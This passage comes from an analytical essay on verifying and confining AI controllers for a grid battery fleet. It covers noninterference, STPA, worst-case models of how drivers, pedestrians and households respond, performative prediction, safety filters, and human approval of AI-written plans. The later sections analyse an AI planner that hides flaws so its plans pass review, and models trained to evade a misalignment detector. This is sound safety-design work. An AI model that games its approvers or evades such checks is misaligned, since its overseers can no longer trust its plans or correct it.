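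The number of approvals also matters, because each one gives the AI an occasion to influence the approver, and the battery company's approver sees 365 plans a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Shorter periods make verification easier, but they also mean more approvals if a person has to sign off every renewal.

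Dalrymple planned monitoring tools for the operating phase that would check whether incoming data still fitted the mathematical model, particularly the assumptions behind the safety proof. Such a monitor needn't display any text written by the AI, but its readings still depend on what the AI has done to the batteries. The AI therefore still has a path to the operator, though a narrower one.

After an incident, investigators read the logs and decide what to change, and the planned tools would have helped people write new safety specifications in response to shortfalls. Harm by this route can be slow. A misleading log in March might lead engineers to relax a temperature limit in June, and a fire might follow in August under a different controller. A designer who considers only one day of operation would miss this delayed harm. Incident review can also become a form of selection, because engineers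 who retire every controller with worrying logs will end up with one whose logs are reassuring.

Dalrymple intended to judge the interfaces by user reviews. Reviews are a sensible way to judge software, but if an interface includes an AI assistant, they could also select for assistants that people like.

The thesis also lists "decision-support tools and/or autonomous AI systems" among its hoped-for products. Of the four energy tasks it lists, only real-time power dispatch clearly ends in machine commands. The other three (forecasting demand, updating network models and planning new transmission capacity) produce information that people are likely to use.

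None of this was a mistake by ARIA, since someone has to set a controller's goals and ARIA never promised full confinement. The interfaces belonged to the area that ARIA later expanded. A buyer who hears that a system outputs only control policies should ask which phases the claim covers.

### Noninterference

For each path on the list, the designer needs a way to check that the AI's choices don't alter what a person sees. Computer security has had a precise version of this property, called noninterference, since 1982. According to SRI, the Californian research institute where it originated, one security domain is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second sees afterwards. Engineers have used the idea to specify military systems that must keep secrets from users with lower clearance. The same mathematics applies here, although the concern is influence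 rather than leaked secrets.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a system as a machine that is always in some state. When user u gives command c in state s, the function do(s, u, c) returns the next state. The function out(s, u) returns what u sees in state s. A user can be a program, so the AI counts as a user.

Let w be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let view(u, w) be what u sees after the machine has run through w from its starting state. For a group of users G, let p(G, w) be the same sequence with all of G's commands deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

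view(u, w) = view(u, p(G, w)) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

If G contains only the AI, then the people in G′ always see what they would have seen had the AI done nothing, so the AI can't communicate through its choice of commands. If two sequences differ only in the AI's commands, deleting those commands from either one leaves the same sequence. What the people in G′ see under each original sequence matches what they would see under this shared one, so they see the same thing in both cases. The definition also covers silence, because an AI that stays silent has chosen a sequence with fewer commands.

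Suppose one battery holds 100 kilowatt-hours and is idle. The AI commands it to charge at 60 kilowatts, and an independent clock then marks the passing of five minutes. The battery now holds 105 kilowatt-hours, ignoring losses. Consider two panels in the control room:

- Panel A counts the clock's five-minute intervals. It shows 1 after this sequence, and it would also show 1 without the AI's command. Since no AI command ever changes the count, the same holds for every sequence, and the panel passes.
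- Panel B shows the stored energy. It reads 105 with the AI's command and 100 without it, so the panel fails.

Almost any reading an operator wants from a battery will fail as Panel B does, because the AI's job is to change the battery. The paper has a more flexible version of the test that deletes only some of the AI's commands. Let A be the set of commands that write to a screen or a log. The designer can then require that the AI's use of A does not interfere with the operator. Panel B passes this test if it takes its reading directly from a meter, because the charging command isn't in A. The AI can't write to the panel, but it can still affect the reading by charging the battery, and the designer has to bound that influence separately.

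A display can pass the test and still be false. In an example from Goguen and Meseguer, the commands that create, change or delete a file do not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must keep showing that user that it doesn't exist, even after somebody has created it. A control-room panel that always showed "all normal" would also pass the test, and it would be dangerous.

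Goguen and Meseguer's method starts from what must not interfere with what, instead of tracing every possible flow of information. They complain that such tracing produces many cases that can't occur but that someone must still analyse. A designer with a complicated causal graph can use the method to rule out many paths at once, for instance by proving that no AI command in A affects anything the operator sees.

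The proof covers only the modelled system, however. Goguen and Meseguer don't try to describe what users learn outside it, so a proof about the control-room software doesn't cover an operator who hears from a neighbour that the lights are flickering. The proof covers the timing of a message only if the designer includes that timing in the output. The definition gives every command a definite result, so a system with random behaviour needs a modified definition that compares probabilities.

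### System-theoretic process analysis

Noninterference is of little help in finding people whom the designer has forgotten. For that, safety engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for working out how people, software and machines can cause harm together even if none of them fails. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that lead to those losses under the worst conditions.
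2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what, and what feedback and other information they receive.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which giving it or not giving it would lead to a hazard.
4. Work out why that might happen.

People appear in the drawing as controllers, like the software. Each person has a mental model, a set of beliefs about what the system is doing. An arrow from a manager to an operator doesn't imply that the operator will obey. In the battery example, the operator's command to disconnect a battery can be unsafe in four ways.

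| Type of unsafe action | Example | Paths to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The operator doesn't disconnect a battery when it is necessary | Battery 17 overheats and stays connected | A missing alarm, or a display that looks normal |
| The operator disconnects when it is dangerous | The operator disconnects healthy batteries during a shortage, and a district loses power | A false alarm, or a reading that the operator misunderstood |
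| The operator acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator waits for a second alarm while a fire starts | A delay in the display |
| The disconnection is too short or too long | The operator reconnects a battery before its cells have cooled | No temperature reading from disconnected batteries |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, which is plausible, but analysts may still miss dangerous situations within each one. The categories are most useful for finding dangerous situations in which the system sends nothing, which analysts would easily miss if they only examined its messages. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) includes in the first category a case that is also easy to miss, in which a person can overturn a decision-support tool's mistaken recommendation but fails to do so, perhaps because of automation bias, a tendency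 to trust what the machine suggests. The analysis should therefore also include the approver who signs a bad plan.

Missing feedback can be a physical sensation, not just a message. The handbook describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although they were the same pedals as in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software didn't reproduce the dip, so pilots braked harder and for longer. An engineer who had listed only the instruments and warnings would have missed the cause.

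STPA suits a guarantee that must hold for every response in a stated set, because it is a worst-case analysis. Analysts must not drop an unsafe action from the list because it seems unlikely or because a safeguard already exists. But Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure doesn't usually capture purely physical relationships, such as two components being close together, so it may omit the hum of a battery's fans. Someone should also walk round the site and note what people can see, hear and feel.

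It helps to work in both directions, forward from the system's outputs to the people who perceive them, and backward from the decisions that could cause a fire, a shock or a power cut to the information that informs each one. Any source that turns up only in the backward search points to a gap in the inventory. The decision to set an alarm threshold is a good place to begin. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. It found that the public record specifies controls such as sandboxing and limits on access, but not who writes the policy each one enforces. If the engineer who sets the battery company's alarm thresholds relies on a report by the AI, that report belongs on the list.

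In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) provide prompts to help engineers find causes specific to AI. They stress that an AI can create a hazard even when it does exactly what its training taught it. Their work does not yet cover systems with a controller that is part human and part AI, and they leave open whether the method can be applied to AI with general abilities at or above human level. A very capable AI might find a path that the analysts never imagined.

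Even for ordinary systems, Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts working from the same sources to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They see the benefit in making such judgements open to audit, not in eliminating them.

A company can estimate how many paths it has missed by having two teams compile the list separately. Suppose one team finds 12 paths and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. Together they have found 14. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12 paths, or two thirds. If its 10 paths are also two thirds of all paths, there are 15 in total, including one that neither team found. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the teams search independently and that every path is equally easy to find, but both teams are likely to miss the same obscure paths.

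## Modelling people affected by what the machine does

Some of the paths on the battery company's list can't be cut. A setpoint affects people even though nobody reads it, because the battery that receives it changes how much power the grid has to spare. That can change the price of electricity, which households on flexible tariffs use to decide whether to charge their cars. If the setpoints lead to a power cut, people may light candles or start petrol generators, and when the supply returns, thousands of fridges and heaters switch on at once. A vehicle affects people more directly, since everyone nearby can see it move.

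These people receive no messages from the AI, but the causal-path condition still applies if their responses can lead to a forbidden harm. How hard the condition is to meet depends on how much their behaviour varies and whether the machine changes it.

### How people behave around driverless vehicles

Driverless cars provide some of the best evidence on how people respond to a machine that isn't talking to them. Dalrymple and colleagues worried that drivers might become more aggressive around such cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found some support for this in recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. They compared 706 cases of drivers changing lanes into the space ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of drivers doing so ahead of a nearby human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo cars and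 9.57 metres for the others. A similar difference remained when they compared only cars travelling at similar speeds.

This could be bullying, but the data fit other explanations too. Gaps of less than five metres, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%). In 91.4% of the Waymo cases, the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap wasn't closing at that moment. According to the paper, the Waymo also follows at a greater distance than human drivers do, which may create the openings that people use. The paper's distances need some caution, because the median smallest separation during a lane change is 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap at the start of the same manoeuvre. The paper's definitions seem to rule that out.

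Pedestrians may respond in the opposite way. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used recordings of dangerous encounters in six American cities to train separate models of how pedestrians avoid self-driving and human-driven vehicles. The simulated pedestrians reacted faster to self-driving vehicles, crossed more slowly in front of them and gave way more often. The yielding rates come from encounters the models generated, so they are weaker evidence than counts from real encounters.

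Smaller studies are inconclusive. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, a 2025 case study with 13 participants, five said they took the initiative around automated vehicles and seven said they became more cautious. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people hesitated before crossing in front of a self-driving car, and an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a greater intention to cross in front of one in risky situations. People's questionnaire answers may differ from what they do at the kerb.

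Drivers' responses may depend partly on recognising that a car is automated. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field experiment in which drivers behaved differently behind an automated car only when they could see that it was automated. A manufacturer could reduce this effect by making the car look ordinary, although drivers might still notice how it drives. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving-simulator study in which people's driving differed significantly depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. The paper describes each kind of driver behaviour with a response map, a rule that gives the driver's acceleration from the state of both cars. If this rule changes with the car's policy, data collected under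 one policy may be a poor guide to how drivers will respond to the next.

Safety equipment can have the same effect. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a small self-driving vehicle with a top speed of 0.2 metres per second. A person in the vehicle held a switch that cut the power when released, and used it three times. The pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person with the switch and would have been less aggressive without it. So an engineer who measures how pedestrians behave around a vehicle and then adds an emergency stop may have to measure again.

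### Listing responses instead of predicting them

The evidence is too mixed for a designer to safely assume that people will be either bolder or more careful around a machine. A nondeterministic model includes both possibilities, so the designer doesn't have to choose. For drivers, it might specify only that any nearby car can brake, accelerate and steer as hard as its tyres and engine allow, without assigning probabilities to these manoeuvres.

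As in the causal-graph test, a policy π must be safe enough under every response r in the set R. What matters is therefore the lowest probability of an acceptable outcome,

W(π) = min ψ(π, m_r) over all r in R,

which must be at least 1 − p for an acceptable risk p.

This is stricter than taking an average. Suppose a car's policy is safe with probability 0.9999 if other drivers are cautious and 0.99 if they are bold, and the specification requires 0.999. If the designer is 95% sure that drivers will be cautious, the average is about 0.9994, which meets the specification, but the worst case of 0.99 does not. The average depends on the designer's 95%, and the studies above provide little basis for that figure.

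Dalrymple and colleagues explain that some of the behaviours in the set can still be random. One might be that of a driver who brakes within a second 99 times out of 100.

A list of limits can be short, which helps auditors. For example, an auditor can read "no pedestrian runs faster than 12 metres per second" and look for a counterexample.

Under the 2024 definition, the world model's only memory is what the present state contains. Drivers who have learned over several months that a car always gives way will behave differently from drivers who have never seen such a car, and the model can only distinguish them if the state records this experience. It is often simpler to include the most experienced and most impatient drivers in R from the start.

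If a designer combines a strong model of the machinery with a weak model of people, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, the weak model limits the guarantee. If the converter model has a one in a million chance of being wrong, and people have a one in a hundred chance of doing something outside R, the designer can't claim a total risk much below one in a hundred, and a better converter model would barely lower it.

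Their sketch of a self-driving system shows how to handle this. In a specified set of scenarios, the car meets a full specification of safety and performance. Outside them, a backup system meets a smaller core specification, using a world model with weaker assumptions. Monitors check whether the assumptions still hold during operation, and switch to the backup before problems occur. For the batteries, the bans on fires and shocks could form the core, because a designer can often meet them whatever households do. The ban on power cuts would hold only while households behave as expected.

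### Ten thousand households

Suppose 10,000 households near the batteries each have 2 kilowatts of load that they can switch off, mostly slow car chargers, for a total of 20 megawatts (MW). On a winter evening the controller holds back some of its stored energy, the price rises, and the company expects half of the households to switch off their load, which would cut demand by 10 MW. The company keeps 5 MW in reserve in case the forecast is wrong. The grid will be short of power if too few households respond and have a surplus if too many do.

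Whether 5 MW is enough depends on which shares the designer includes in R.

| Share of households that may respond | Possible cut in demand | Largest error in the forecast | Is 5 MW enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share | 0 to 20 MW | 10 MW | No |
| 25% to 75% | 5 to 15 MW | 5 MW | Just |
| 40% to 60% | 8 to 12 MW | 2 MW | Yes |

If the designer assumes nothing about the households except what equipment they own, the verifier must reject the policy. If evidence supports a range of 40% to 60%, the verifier can accept the same policy with the same batteries. The two cases differ only in a claim about how people behave, so the guarantee depends on a one-line model of human response.

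That line needs good evidence. Suppose the company has records of 300 earlier price rises, and the share stayed between 40% and 60% every time. By a standard statistical rule, the company can then be 95% confident that the chance of an exception is at most about 1% per price rise. With one price rise a day, that could still mean three or four exceptions a year. The reserve would cover the milder ones, but 300 evenings without an exception are too few to show that a power cut will happen less than once in a thousand years.

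The households all see the same price and the same weather, and many of them probably use the same charging app. A faulty update to that app could make every one of them respond, or none. If a designer instead assumed that each household decides independently, as if by tossing a coin, the standard deviation of the response would be only 50 households, or 0.1 MW. An error of 5 MW would then seem practically impossible, at 50 standard deviations from the mean. Nondeterminism is useful here because it doesn't require the designer to work out how closely households' decisions are linked.

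The company can also reduce the evidence it needs by changing the system. If it limits the flexible tariff to 5,000 households, the total flexible load is 10 MW and the expected response is 5 MW, so the forecast can't be wrong by more than 5 MW however households respond. The company loses half of the flexibility but no longer has to assume what share responds. Doubling the reserve to 10 MW would also remove that assumption, and all 10,000 households could stay on the tariff. Alternatively, the company could fix prices in advance without involving the controller. It would still have to forecast demand, but the controller could no longer change demand through the price.

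Even the cautious versions contain assumptions that a buyer should check. The 2 kilowatts must be a limit that the wiring or the charger enforces, because if it is only an average, some households could switch off much more. The share also leaves out timing. Cars that don't charge at six o'clock still need charging by morning, and if their owners all plug them in when the price falls at nine, the company may face a second peak that its model of the first doesn't cover.

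### When the policy changes the evidence

Another weakness of the 300 price rises is that they happened under the old controller. A new controller might raise prices more often, and households might tire of responding. R covers this in principle, because each response specifies what people do given everything they have perceived, including months of price rises, but the evidence comes only from people who have experienced the old policy.

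Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a mathematical form. Let θ stand for the settings of a model or policy, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that the world produces once someone has deployed it. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss on a piece of data Z, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here θ appears twice because the settings affect both how well the model handles the data and which data it receives. For the batteries, Z could be an evening's prices and demand, and ℓ the cost of any shortfall.

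There are two ways for θ to be good. An optimal θ has the lowest performative risk of all. A stable θ is the best choice for the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged:

θ_stable minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_stable).

Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models can differ, using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the coin. With squared loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 75%, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts about 83%, but heads come up about 77% of the time.

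The optimal model gives the less accurate probability, yet its expected loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The same effect would be worrying with people in place of the coin. A controller trained towards the optimum may score well by making households more predictable, for instance with price rises so steep that almost everyone has to switch off. It would influence people without sending them any text, and only the safety specification could rule that out.

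If the first model doesn't account for its own influence and uses θ = 0.2, retraining on the resulting data gives 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards the stable value of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and D(θ) doesn't change too sharply with θ. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For example, a company that keeps adjusting its prices to its customers' behaviour last month could go on changing them indefinitely.

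Stability is also easier to check than optimality. One can test whether a model is stable using only the data it produces, but showing that it is optimal requires knowing how the world would respond to every alternative (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). However, stable models can be far from optimal (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021, *Outside the Echo Chamber*). They can also be unsafe. For example, retraining a controller may bring no further improvement, given how households now behave, even though power cuts are still more frequent than the specification allows.

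The verifier needs the probability of harm under D(θ) only for the policy it is about to approve. This is less than optimality requires, but nobody can observe D(θ) before deployment. A trial with 200 households would help to show how they react to a price, but 200 households are too few to affect the price themselves. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app after a concert. Its advice is correct for the first driver, but becomes wrong when everyone takes the quick route and blocks it.

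The basic theory also assumes that the world responds to a policy in the same way whenever someone deploys it. Drivers who slowly get used to self-driving cars break this assumption, and Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss extended versions in which past events can affect how the world responds. The Waymo study shows how the problem could arise. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars allow at least two metres more for drivers who cut in, to match the difference they measured. If larger gaps partly explain why people cut in, the extra two metres may encourage more cutting in and change the difference that a later study would measure.

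### Putting human responses inside the control loop

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that nobody can judge an AI's output in isolation, because its consequences depend on how people respond and what the AI does next. They apply this argument to chatbots as well as machines. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot suggests using a bowl. The advice becomes dangerous if the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave, so a safe chatbot has to say in advance which kind of bowl to use.

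They treat this as a game between the AI and an imaginary adversary who controls the person. At every step the adversary may pick any action within a "predictive action bound", the set of things that the person might do as far as the AI can tell. Let z_t be the AI's internal picture of the situation at time t, and let ℓ(z_t) now stand for the margin of safety, which is negative when something has gone wrong. The value of the starting situation is

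V(z₀) = max over AI policies of [min over permitted human behaviour of (min over t of ℓ(z_t))].

If V(z₀) is at least zero, the AI has a policy that keeps the margin from ever becoming negative, whatever people do within the bound. This extends the worst-case idea by letting the set of possible responses change with the situation, and by letting the AI react to what people have done so far instead of fixing its actions at the start.

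An AI that always followed this policy would be safe but not very useful, so Bajcsy and Fisac add a safety filter. The AI pursues its task as usual, and before each action a monitor checks whether a cautious fallback policy could still prevent harm afterwards. If it couldn't, the filter substitutes a safer action. They prove that, if the system starts in a state from which the fallback is safe and people stay within the bound, the filtered system never enters a defined failure state. This holds for any task policy, so a designer can verify the filter without verifying the complicated AI behind it.

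The filter limits what the controller can do based on an assumption about how many households will respond. Suppose the evening peak lasts an hour and the batteries have to make up any shortfall. If households might not respond at all, the shortfall could reach 10 MW, so the filter must keep 10 megawatt-hours in the batteries when the peak begins. If at least 40% will respond, 2 megawatt-hours are enough, and the controller can use the rest earlier in the day. When unusually few households have responded in the first ten minutes, the filter can widen its bound on the response and hold back more energy. This helps only if the batteries still have some energy left, so the bound must be wide enough at the start.

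The method works best for the systems that confinement is meant for. According to Bajcsy and Fisac, engineers had previously built safety filters only for physical machines, whose states consist of quantities such as position and speed. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, engineers assume limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. These limits are properties of the aircraft, so they hold whether the pilot is calm or panicking. Extending the method to conversation is a research programme, and Bajcsy and Fisac expect it to yield only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

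Two weaknesses matter even for machines. The first is that the theorem concerns failures as the AI represents them, so a controller with a broken temperature sensor could satisfy it while a battery burns. A designer therefore has to prove separately that the sensors detect every harm in the specification. The second weakness is the source of the bound. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a large language model could generate the responses to consider, which would probably produce better sets than an engineer's guesses. But auditors would then have to trust a second powerful AI not to leave out a dangerous response.

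One interesting argument they make for sets is that a filter needs information about which behaviours are possible but not about which are likely, so its predictions are harder to exploit for manipulation. That seems right for the list of behaviours itself, since "between none and all of the households will switch off" wouldn't help anyone influence them. But a language model that produced the list would contain much more information than the list does.

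Wide bounds can also cause problems when people learn to take advantage of them. Soni and Fox describe the Freezing Robot Problem, in which pedestrians discover that a vehicle always stops for them and step out in front of it until it can hardly move. Their own vehicle became more likely to slow down as a pedestrian approached, but there was always some chance it would carry on, so stepping out remained risky. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters and the vehicle won 43%.

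A verifier that considers the worst case would have trouble accepting this policy at normal speeds, because R would have to include a pedestrian who never gives way, and sooner or later the vehicle would fail to give way to that person too. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close may be enough to make people yield, without the threat of a real collision. Their data fit a model in which pedestrians valued avoiding the "crash" at only three seconds of their time, which is plausible for an awkward moment but far too low for an injury. But the experiment took place at a fraction of walking pace with an emergency stop, so it doesn't show that the method would work in traffic.

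### Coarse social models and short-lived policies

A model of people has less to cover when they have little time to respond. Someone who can run at 6 metres per second may be anywhere within 6 metres of where they started after one second, and within 60 metres after ten. A robot arm that re-plans every second needs to account for only the smaller circle, provided it can always stop safely before the next plan begins.

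Dalrymple's early scheme used time limits on a much larger scale. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, describes a high-level policy that might run for a week and narrower agents that might run for a minute. In training, the reward would turn negative if an agent hadn't shut down gracefully by its deadline. When a reader asked whether the world model would have to simulate human behaviour, economics and politics, Kolly replied with what he called a "very simplified, probably wrong" version of Dalrymple's view. In that version, the model should be detailed about physics and chemistry but can be coarser about economics and politics, and in particular it shouldn't simulate millions of people. Each policy soon stops affecting the world, and people can then judge the results and train another one.

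The scheme relies on specifications that protect people regardless of what they think. Davidad's example is that one needn't understand music to know that a listener's hearing is safe below 80 decibels. A coarse model of people is enough for this, because loud sound damages hearing whether or not the listener enjoys it. It isn't enough for harms that arise from people's decisions. For example, people can be crushed at a 75-decibel concert if the crowd rushes towards the stage, which a model of hearing damage wouldn't predict.

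Kolly was himself a bit sceptical of the argument, and said he would remain so until he saw a mathematical model of the human boundaries that an AI must respect, or a very convincing prototype. Kolly and Segerie also thought it unclear how much of human civilisation the world model would have to include.

Time limits help most when people respond more slowly than the policy changes. Voters and legislators can't do much about a controller within a minute, so a designer can often leave politics out of a one-minute guarantee. Pedestrians respond within a second, and charging apps may be faster still, so both have time to respond to a one-minute policy. The guarantee also has to cover effects that continue after the policy expires. For example, a controller that runs for a minute can trip a substation, and people may then light candles for the rest of the night.

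Small effects can also add up over a succession of short policies. Suppose each day's policy makes households slightly less willing to respond, lowering the expected share by 0.1 percentage points. The change is far too small to affect any daily guarantee. But after 100 days the share has fallen from 50% to 40%, the edge of the designer's assumed range, and after 250 days it reaches 25%, where the 5 MW reserve only just covers the error if the company still forecasts 50%. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad was optimistic about finding specifications that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

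The company can guard against slow drift by measuring the share before renewing each policy and refusing to renew once the share nears the edge of R. Updating the forecast as well would keep the error small, but it would turn the sequence of policies into the retraining loop that Perdomo and colleagues studied, which settles down only if households don't react too strongly to each change. Daily measurements are too slow to catch a faulty app update that changes everyone's behaviour within an hour, so the company also needs either a reserve that covers any share or fewer households on the tariff.

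## Plans that a person must approve

The battery company's AI sends the approver a plan every day, so the plan is a message, and it takes effect only if the approver approves it. On the causal graph, the path runs from the plan to the approver's belief that it is sound, then to the approval, the setpoints, the cell temperature and perhaps a fire. Keeping the setpoints off every screen doesn't remove this path, because the approver acts before any setpoint goes out.

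A designer can sometimes bound the path without predicting the approver. Suppose the verifier has checked the day's plan against the specification, along with a cautious fallback schedule that runs if the approver rejects the plan or doesn't reply. The set R then contains three responses (yes, no and silence), and the guarantee holds for each. The verifier must also check sequences of responses, since Monday's schedule determines how much energy the batteries hold on Tuesday. The approver must have no other way to act on the plan. If something in it persuades the approver to raise a temperature limit, that response lies outside R.

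With this arrangement, the approver can neither break nor strengthen the guarantee. Companies usually want an approver because the specification may have missed something. The approver may know, for example, that a street market will open tomorrow beside battery 12, where the plan has the cooling fans blowing hot air all afternoon. Once anyone relies on the approver to catch such flaws, safety depends on the approver's judgement of material that the AI writes.

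### The independent audit

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that approval is weaker evidence of quality when the AI knows what people approve of. They imagine engineers using an advanced AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The engineers first run it in a sandbox on data for a made-up city, and then on more outlandish data to see whether it still works. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence. The engineers must then decide whether to run the AI on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

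Kumar and Garrabrant think the reliability of the engineers' approval depends largely on whether the AI models people. If it models transit but not the engineers, it can't aim at their approval, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models what engineers like, its designs will partly suit passengers and partly suit the engineers who judge them. Where those two aims conflict, the engineers should worry that the design favors their approval over passengers' needs, because they have measured only their approval.

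What people would want on reflection can differ from what they approve using a particular evaluation procedure, such as a yes or no after a limited look. Similarly, an exam mark reflects how much a student knows if they learned the material, but if they studied only past papers, it reflects how well they sit exams, and a higher mark may be weaker evidence of what they know. Kumar and Garrabrant want an independent audit, in which the auditor's judgement shares as little information as possible with the process that produced the design. They apply the same reasoning to things that nobody planned to audit, because an AI with a good psychological model of its supervisors can work out which loopholes they will overlook.

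They offer this as a reason for caution and don't estimate how much weaker the evidence becomes. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose 10% of the plans that reach the approver have a flaw, and the approver passes 90% of the good plans and 20% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 900 are good and 810 of those pass. Another 100 are flawed and 20 of those pass. The approver has therefore approved 830 plans, of which 20, or about 2.4%, are flawed. In general, if f is the share of flawed plans, b the pass rate for flawed plans and g the pass rate for good ones, then

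share of flawed plans among those approved = f·b / (f·b + (1 − f)·g).

Now suppose the planner learns to make its flawed plans look as good as the others.

| Flawed plans that pass | Plans approved out of 1,000 | Flawed plans among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 860 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 90% | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| 100% | 910 | 100 | 11% |

At 90%, the share of flawed plans is the same after review as before it, so the company learns nothing from the review. Above 90%, an approved plan is slightly more likely to be flawed than one that hasn't been reviewed. Out of the company's 365 plans a year, the approver would approve about 7 flawed ones in the first row and about 33 in the third.

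The approval rate rises from 83% to 90% whether the planner hides every flaw in its plans or stops making flawed plans. A manager who looks only at approvals can't tell which has happened and will be pleased either way.

Even the honest 2.4% falls far short of the kind of guarantee these designs aim for. If the company wanted no more than one approved plan in 100,000 to be flawed, the approver could approve only about one in every 12,000 flawed plans. Nobody could establish that rate by testing an approver who sees one plan a day.

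### Selection by repeated rejection

Removing the AI's knowledge of people reduces the problem, but Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it doesn't eliminate it. They distinguish optimisation inside the system, where the AI shapes its output to suit a model of human approval, from a slower process outside it. When an audit finds a weird or flawed design, the engineers reject it, debug the AI and try again. Over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the audit doesn't catch, even if no version knows anything about auditors. Kumar and Garrabrant consider the outer process weaker and less worrying, partly because it happens less often. An AI might compare a million candidate plans with its model of the approver in the time it takes engineers to debug one version.

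Even the weaker effect isn't negligible, though. Suppose the company can choose from many planners, all of which produce flawed plans 10% of the time. Half of them make obvious mistakes, which the approver passes 20% of the time, and the other half make subtle ones, which the approver passes 90% of the time. The company tries each planner for 30 days and discards it as soon as the approver catches a flaw. A planner with obvious mistakes has an 8% chance of being caught each day, so it has about an 8% chance of surviving the month. A planner with subtle mistakes has a 1% chance of being caught each day and about a 74% chance of surviving. About nine in ten of the surviving planners therefore make subtle mistakes. Selection alone has raised the share of approved plans with a flaw from 6.4% to 9.3%, without any planner learning anything.

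Rejection in this example only concentrates a fault that was already there. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why that is still much better than training against the test. In his example, 10% of the AIs a developer might train are aligned, meaning they have the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of the others, but a slight change to a misaligned AI would make it pass. If the developer trains an AI to pass, the chance that it is aligned probably stays near 10%, because training will find the slight change. If the developer instead tests only finished AIs, discarding each failure and starting afresh, an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule.

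MacDermott compares this to trying to give a fortune to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence works quite well, unless a poster has announced the sentence in advance, because then people who don't speak French will look it up.

Real development falls between the two cases, since engineers use the result of one attempt to choose the next. MacDermott accepts that this lets some overfitting back in, but says it is far less of a problem in practice than with training. The chance that an approved plan is flawed also depends on how many of the candidates are good. If 90% of plans are flawed on a difficult day, and the planner keeps submitting fresh ones until the approver in the first calculation says yes, the approved plan has a 67% chance of being flawed, even though the approver is no worse than before.

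### Tasks carry information about people

The task itself can also give a planner information about people, even if its designer wants it to have none. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a transit system is for people to use, so it is hard to specify the task without modelling them at all. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. The battery planner's data would show when people cook dinner, and its specification would show what the company is afraid of.

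Such leaks seem tolerable for a planner trained only on grid data, because knowing when people cook dinner is little help in predicting which kind of chart reassures an approver. They seem less tolerable for a planner built from a frontier model, because its developer has probably already trained it on human ratings.

### Does training on approval make outputs more convincing?

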